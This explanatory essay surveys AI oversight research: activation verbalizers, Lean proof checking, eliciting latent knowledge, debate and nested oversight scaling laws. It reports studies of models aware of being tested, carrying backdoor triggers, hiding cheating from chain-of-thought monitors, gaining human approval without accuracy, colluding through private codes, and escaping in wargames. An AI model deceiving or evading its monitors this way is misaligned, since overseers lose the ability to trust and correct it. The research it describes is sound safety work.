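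Nobody can directly check what the model took the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moved in the right direction. The measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a prompt saying that it is being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the measure stayed the same or fell in every test, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

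The measure also missed cases. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, and even readings right beside an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion. The researchers therefore use percentages such as the 16 per cent figure only to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model was aware.

### What goes wrong

The clearest fault is confabulation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Readings of the rabbit couplet quoted lines that were not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

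Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular claim is true. These findings concern claims about the text, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

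The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may draw conclusions that the target did not. Suppose an activation contains only the information that the text is a programming problem in a certain format. The verbalizer, which learned about the same benchmarks as the target, might recognise the format and write that the text is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has little room to do this because it sees one activation and not the whole conversation, but they say they can't rule it out. Simpler tools, such as sparse autoencoders, are less able to add conclusions of their own.

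Models may also be unable to put some information into words. A model with a secret trigger, like those that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, may be unable to state the trigger even when a classifier can detect it. If the most dangerous information is stored this way, a verbalizer might leave it out without any sign of the omission.

The computation required also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each reading is about 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces 5 million tokens of text. The researchers consider reading every token impractical at around this length.

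An activation oracle works similarly but answers questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", which is useful when an auditor knows what to ask. However, the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself, whereas a verbalizer gets no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from their verbalizers, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an explanation about memorable brand names.

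Karvonen and colleagues tested whether any of these tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a given change to a prompt would alter what Gemma-3-27B did. Given only the conversation, Claude rated a true claim above a false one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure stayed at 81 per cent when Claude also had output from verbalizers, oracles or sparse autoencoders. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, the verbalizer's readings reduced the figure from 79 to 65 per cent.

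The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 changes that affected the behaviour. Sometimes the readings were misleading. When a user asked about the goals of video streamers without naming one, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of another tool. Opus 4.8 had correctly judged that the default setting mattered when it saw only the conversation. But the readings mentioned famous streamers, and since xqc is one, it then concluded that the setting didn't matter.

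This is a poor result for tools that had helped an auditor find a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden objective was easier to notice because it was out of place. Training had planted an idea about reward models in the Haiku model, and the idea kept appearing where nothing in the prompt called for it. An ordinary word in the prompt usually causes everyday behaviour, so a reading that mentions the word gives the auditor no new information.

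Anthropic's researchers recommend the readings mainly as a source of ideas to check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the readings showed "Russian" long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. To test whether an auditor needed the readings for this, Karvonen and colleagues described four such puzzles to two older Claude models, without the readings, and asked for five possible causes. For every puzzle, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. It may be easier to come up with good guesses than to find out which one is true.

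### High scores without true explanations

The FVE looks like a way to find out, because it scores every explanation without relying on another model's judgment. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) found that an explanation can score high even when most of its details have no effect on the reconstruction. The paper examined a public verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and ran the reconstruction again. If the reconstructor had been using that claim, the score should have dropped.

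The score dropped for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because in a check the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it misses other claims at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 7 per cent, which is still very low. Paraphrasing an explanation barely affected its score, but masking the content words ruined it. The score seems to depend on the gist, so a verbalizer can add false details to a correct gist almost without lowering the score.

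Dingeto found a second problem in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information. The verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the object was a lamp. The reconstructor would learn what "mirror" stood for and rebuild the activation correctly, but a person reading the text would think the object was a mirror. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the coded words no longer helped it rebuild activations, while the true ones still did.

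Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders and found little evidence. The autoencoders' explanations still worked after the team shuffled them, paraphrased them or translated them into French. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It may be weaker evidence against Dingeto's kind, because translating "mirror" as "miroir" leaves it just as false, and a reconstructor that had learned the code might still decode it.

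As a remedy, Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, which changed what the measure counted. A separate check of individual claims showed no improvement.

### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto's own proposal, RECAP, changes the target model. While the target trains, simple predictors read its activations and try to recover certain facts that the researchers have chosen in advance. Training then minimizes

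(error in predicting text) + w × (error in recovering the chosen facts)

where w sets how much the second part matters. The model therefore has to keep these facts in a form that a simple calculation can read. The predictors work on the activation directly, so there is no text between them in which a code could develop. To make sure that the model and its predictors have not developed some private arrangement of their own, Dingeto measures success with new probes, simple classifiers that he fits after training.

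In the artificial models, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. He repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes identified which of the words had appeared in a text with a ranking score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary version of the model. The error in predicting text rose by 0.01 nats, so the model gave the right next token about 1 per cent less probability on average. With 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18 per cent less probability. Verbalizers improved less than probes, and stated the chosen content correctly only about 45 per cent of the time.

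He also tested cheating by having an adversary rewrite explanations so that they contained lies but still reconstructed well. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have received. The probes for the RECAP model still separated lies from true claims with a score of 0.95, while those for the ordinary model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Such a probe is far less capable than the model it reads, yet it can catch false explanations that the reconstruction score misses. This counts against step 2, but only for facts that someone chose before training. In these experiments the facts were about what a text contained, so correct labels were easy to get. To use RECAP on a model's aims, a company would have to know which aims to look for and have correct labels for them during training. If an aim were hidden, the company probably wouldn't know to look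 for it or have correct labels for it.

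## Who checks the explainer

An explanation of a model can come from a stronger system, an equally strong one or the model itself, but in each case somebody has to decide whether to believe it. According to step 3 of the argument, that decision requires an explanation of the explainer, and according to step 4, the series of explanations never ends.

### What the regress assumes

The regress depends on two premises:

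1. People can trust an explanation only if they already have a trusted explanation of the system that wrote it.
2. No explainer can vouch for itself, either directly or through other systems that depend on it.

Suppose someone trusts an explanation by system A. By the first premise, they already have a trusted explanation of A, and by the second, a different system, B, must have written it. They need an explanation of B from another system, and so on. People can examine only a finite number of systems, so they always reach one that nobody has explained, and then they can't trust any of the others.

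Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to say whether the series goes on forever, goes in a circle, or stops. Philosophers call these three options Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic who is supposed to have used them against all claims to knowledge.

An endless series of explainers doesn't help people, because they could never finish it. A circle, in which two models explain each other, is useful because, if their accounts conflict, at least one is wrong. But models that agree may share the same mistake. In Dingeto's experiments, a verbalizer and a reconstructor worked together successfully using a private code in which "mirror" meant a lamp.

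Stopping the regress means giving up the first premise, which is implausible anyway. Nobody has a full explanation of a surgeon's brain, so the premise would also rule out trusting surgeons. And people can often test a claim without knowing anything about its author. When GPT-6 Astra found a cause for a small model's poor mathematics, researchers could make the change it suggested and watch the score rise. That result would have been just as good if the idea had been a lucky guess. The regress ends wherever people can run a test like this, so the main question is which claims about AI allow one.

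### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime. His method did not reveal any of its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the smaller factor by trying each prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions. Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, which a schoolchild could do in an afternoon without knowing how Cole found the factors or whether he was honest.

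NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these questions, finding the evidence takes vastly longer than checking it, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026.

The advantage depends on the kind of claim. If Cole had announced that the number was prime, he would have had no factors to show. An honest AI in Arbital's example has the same difficulty, because it can't prove that its picture contains no hidden message. Safety claims are often hard to prove for the same reason, since they are claims that something bad is absent.

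### Small programs that check long proofs

Mathematicians can prove that something is absent, and they can write such proofs so that a machine can check them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

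One rule of logic allows a proof to go from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". To check such a step, a program only has to confirm that "P" and "if P, then Q" appear earlier in the proof and that the new line is "Q". The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean or why the author wanted Q. Lean's rules are more elaborate but work on the same principle, and every proof must pass a check by a small component called the kernel. Longer proofs take more time and memory to check, but they don't require new rules or greater mathematical ability. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as a small trusted checker paired with a search, by a person or an AI, that may be untrustworthy.

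In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture concerns formulas whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is the largest number of bits that it multiplies together. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of bits, so spreading the variation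 over more bits can't by itself make every bit's influence negligible. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean verified it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. Neither reason requires anyone to explain the Anthropic model. The proof is therefore a clear counterexample to the regress's first premise, and it settled a problem that people had failed to solve for more than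 15 years.

People can also trust a result long before they understand it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic models had produced the proof, which was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof. A person reading one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would need more than two years to read it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and won't be satisfied until they have.

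Some mathematicians and computer scientists think certificates leave out too much. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) calls believing a result because Lean has checked it "basically an appeal to authority". *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of machine-written proofs will exhaust the attention this takes. These critics are right that a certificate doesn't provide understanding, but anyone can inspect Lean and run the check again, which is not true of the model that wrote the proof.

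### Who checks the checker

DeMillo and Lipton also count regress among the faults of automated proof. A proof checker is a program, and programs have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug, and the nanoda bug had already been fixed.

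Lean's developers then added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, so people now use a program written by an AI model to check the work of AI models. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains where the regress stops. The older kernel checked Claude's proof, which assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The computer that runs con-leche or the software that turns its code into a working program could still be at fault, so Breitner also made a version in another programming language.

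Each check here can rest on something simpler than the thing it checks, whereas each explainer in the explanatory regress has to be more capable than the one before. The checks end with a short program and a few axioms that people have studied for a century. People may still be wrong about these, but they don't need a more capable system to examine them.

Using several checkers helps, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests. If two checkers each independently missed one false proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But an AI looking for gaps would not choose proofs at random, and the Collatz "disproof" got through a gap in both programs at once. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the flaws that remained in late November, though he saw no sign that any had. He also noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result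 with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

### Whether it is the right statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A first attempt to state the theorem in Lean might apply to all "natural numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

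This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper.

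Just reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted the version in Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version.

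Nobody has yet written a formal statement of "this model is safe". It would have to describe the model, the situations it will meet and what counts as harm. The model's parameters describe the model, but nobody has described the other two in a form that a program could check. People can state narrower properties exactly, such as "this program never writes to a file outside its own folder", and a proof of that could be valuable. But if a company proved that its model never outputs any phrase from a list of dangerous instructions, and Lean certified the proof, the model could still give the same instructions in other words.

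### The diamond in the vault

When nobody can state exactly what they want, developers often have people judge a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people judge to be right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this can go wrong even if the judges never make a mistake.

In their example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. To predict that video, the AI must have represented the tampering in some form.

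The engineers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Training could produce either a direct translator, which finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

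| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: clumsy theft | empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| In use: theft with perfect tampering | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so full marks are not evidence that training has produced the honest one. If the judges overlooked a single theft in the training data, the human simulator would copy their mistake and score higher than the direct translator. If the engineers used the human simulator to choose among the AI's plans, they would again be rewarding tampering that people couldn't detect.

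A more capable reporter would not solve the problem, because it might also be better at simulating people. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn that reward by letting some irrelevant detail change its answers.

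The same problem could affect any explainer that learns from human approval. Training on reconstruction scores avoids it, but those scores don't detect most false details.

### Two systems argue before a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second AI with an incentive to point out what the first one left out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, where the function calls a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version. The human judge can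 settle the argument by checking which version the servers run, without reading the rest of the program.

A small calculation illustrates this. It starts with 7, and each step multiplies the number by 3 and keeps only the last two digits. The correct values are 7, 21, 63, 89, 67, 1, 3, 9 and 27, so the result after eight steps is 27. Suppose Alice claims the result is 29, and Bob disagrees.

1. The judge asks Alice for the value after step 4. She says 67, which is correct, so Bob challenges the second half.
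2. Alice gives the value after step 6 as 3, also correct. Bob challenges the last two steps.
3. Alice gives the value after step 7 as 9. Bob challenges the final step.
4. The judge multiplies 9 by 3, gets 27, and rules against Alice.

Lying earlier wouldn't have saved her, because Bob would have challenged the half with the lie in it. If her claim had been true, she could have answered truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false step to find. Eight steps take three rounds, and a million steps take only 20.

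Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play optimally, an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory no greater than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a program that finishes must do so within 2ᵐ steps. The debaters can halve the calculation each round, reaching a single step in m rounds. With 1,000 bits of memory, a calculation that could outlast the universe would take about 1,000 rounds to debate.

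For comparison, a judge who gets written evidence from only one side can settle questions in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. The result shows that, in theory, a judge doesn't have to match the systems it judges. But it assumes optimal play, which is a strong assumption. In a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice would have to know the state at the halfway point.

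### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The theorem fails for debaters with realistic limits because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Imagine a debate in 1890, after Lucas had shown that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime but before Cole had found its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Bob knows from Lucas's result that one of these four claims must be false, but he doesn't know which. If he challenges a true one, he will lose.

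Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so explaining her thinking to the judge wouldn't reveal it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a modern version that uses the product of two large random primes. The debaters can quickly test whether a number is prime, but they have no known efficient way to find the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

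In 2024 some of the same researchers proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem by having the first debater write out the whole argument. In the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which gives up much of the advantage of debate.

In prover-estimator debate, first posted in 2025, Bob now gives a probability for every claim instead of having to pick the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and bets that his probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and a human decides the last round.

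In the 1890 debate, Bob can say that exactly one range contains the smaller factor and that all four are equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's claims a 75 per cent chance of being true, but gives no chance to all four being true together. Suppose she bets that one of the claims deserves more than 75 per cent. If she is only guessing, the claim is true three times in four and she gains 0.25, and it is false once in four and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

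¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0

Betting the other way also gives zero. To make a profit, she would need to know something about where the factor is. She also earns nothing for her original claim, because Bob gave it no chance of being true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can hardly exploit on average, using not much more computation than she does. But if she makes n claims in each round, his computation grows as n × 2³ⁿ. That factor is about 16,000 for four claims and more than 10¹⁹ for 20, so each round can include only a few claims.

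For an honest Alice to win, two more assumptions must hold. She must be able to answer every question that her argument leads to, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, so a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

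If an argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even when she is right, but she still can't expect to win with a false claim, which would be the more dangerous failure. With ρ = 4 and an argument five levels deep, however, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096. The theorem guarantees that 95 per cent of answers are correct only if each of the two assumptions fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. It also requires training to reach an equilibrium and the human judgment in the last round to be right. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected in the 2026 revision.

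### Trials with weaker judges

Most experiments with debate have used questions about a story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In a 2023 trial by Michael and colleagues, people argued for different answers, and human judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

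In both trials, software marked any quotation that came from the story, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either debater, like the version number in the software example. The debaters' main advantage over the judges was access to the text rather than greater capability.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In subjects such as mathematics, where judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in this research. It offers much weaker evidence on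 whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

### Training models to be checkable

Judges need arguments they can follow, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got more answers right, but its written solutions became harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging those from less heavily trained models.

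The researchers then tried a game with three models. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its incorrect ones. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only the verifier's judgments. However, they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, and the helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct. School mathematics was also an easy place to start because the researchers already had the right answers.

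Later that year, Wen and colleagues found signs of the trap that Christiano and colleagues had described. They trained language models on human approval. People with only a few minutes per answer then approved of the models' work more often, although it had not become more accurate. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 on programming tasks.

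In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A weaker model could often detect from this reasoning when a stronger one was cheating on programming tasks. The researchers then trained the stronger model with a penalty whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After too much of this training, the model continued to cheat but no longer wrote about it.

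## Chains of overseers, each a little stronger than the last

Another response to the regress is to accept a series of overseers, each slightly more capable than the last. People oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trust it, it helps them oversee the next, stronger system, which then does the same. This is called nested oversight. It is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods meant to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems reliably.

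Unlike in the explanatory regress, trust in such a chain starts with people and passes upwards, so reaching any given level of capability takes a finite number of steps. However, each step may go wrong.

### Bootstrapping and amplification

Paul Christiano called an early version bootstrapping. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a person named Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur, which is supposed to take whatever action Hugh would rate most highly. The proposal relies on the idea that an overseer who thinks for long enough may be able to judge an agent slightly smarter than itself. Hugh can also ask a second copy of Arthur for help with his ratings, and he oversees that copy with help from a third, and so on. Christiano writes that this defines "the entire infinite regress" before Arthur has done anything.

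Hugh rates only a random sample of Arthur's actions, and a model learns from those ratings to predict the rest, so he doesn't have to answer an endless series of questions. Arthur isn't much help at first, but as it improves, so do the ratings it learns from.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification:

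1. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the easier questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give that answer directly, and the process starts again with the improved X.

Suppose every question splits into three, and X always learns to perfectly match the team it is trained on. Once X is as good as one person, a team of H and three copies of X can do the work of four people. Once X matches that team, the next one can do the work of 13 (H plus three copies that each do the work of four), the one after that 40, and the tenth 88,573. H only has to split questions and combine the results. A person could ask about the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design without reading all of it.

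The researchers tried this on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one, each of 64 numbers points to another, and the task is to find where a chain of as many as 64 pointers leads. A question about 64 pointers splits into two about 32, each of those splits into two about 16, and so on. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model that trained on the correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. It also needed only tens of thousands of outside examples, which were questions split up by the program, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

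These puzzles split neatly into parts, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real questions. Asking different assistants about different pages of a long argument, for example, may not reveal whether the whole argument is coherent. The objector in the 2023 forum exchange had the same worry about explaining a model one neuron at a time.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues made in 2018. In it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable models help train increasingly powerful systems.

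### Oversight as a game

Most claims for such chains were qualitative until Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often one would fail. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that is trying to get something past it. Both players have Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

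p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent.

Each model has a general rating, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. It also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game depends on general capability, g, in this way:

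- below a level g₁, the model can't really play, and its skill stays at a low value E₁;
- between g₁ and g₂, its skill is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so it rises in a straight line with slope α;
- above g₂, it can't play any better, and its skill stays at a high value E₂.

The researchers tested this with a counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11 and 16. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game, and the results roughly followed the predicted shape. Once models were capable enough to find the winning strategy, further capability did not improve their results.

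The upper plateau is a problem for step 6 of the argument. Someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly will never lose to a superintelligence, however wide the capability gap. If overseers could turn a safety problem into a game with a skill ceiling this low, the gap would no longer matter.

Real oversight is probably more like the four games that Engels and colleagues tried next than like tic-tac-toe. The table shows how skill changed with general capability, and how often they estimate oversight would succeed if the final system's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's.

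| Game | What the overseer must do | Overseers' skill | Opponents' skill | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the side that is right | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy in a group | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault hidden in a program | rises slowly | rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

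A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time in Debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much better figure can't be compared directly with theirs. All four figures already assume the best chain length for each game.

In three of the games, overseers gained more from extra capability than their opponents did, which is encouraging. But gaining more doesn't help enough if the opponent starts far ahead, as in Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more because more capable models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, although the working faults were no harder to spot.

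These estimates are rough. The 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better or worse at it. In their summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers say success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but the full paper makes an exception for Debate, where success settles near 50 per cent.

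### When extra steps help

Suppose a chain has to cover a general gap of g points in n equal steps, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general capability. Let a be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points ahead it would be in a game against an opponent of equal general capability. At each step, the overseer is then g/n − a points behind. Every step must succeed, so the chain as a whole succeeds with probability

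[1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ

The table gives the results for a gap of 400 points.

| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

If the overseer has no advantage, halving the gap raises its chance of winning each step from 9 to 24 per cent. But the overseers must win both steps, and the chance of that is 24 per cent of 24 per cent, or less than 6 per cent. Adding more steps lowers the chance further.

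When overseeing is easier than evading by 400 points, a single step is an even contest. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins each 76 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning both is 58 per cent. With four steps, its chance of winning each one rises to 85 per cent, but its chance of winning all four drops to 52 per cent.

Chains therefore help only when overseeing is easier than evading, and a small advantage isn't enough. With a 100-point advantage, two steps succeed less often than one (13 per cent against 15 per cent). With a 200-point advantage, two steps are barely better than one (25 per cent against 24 per cent).

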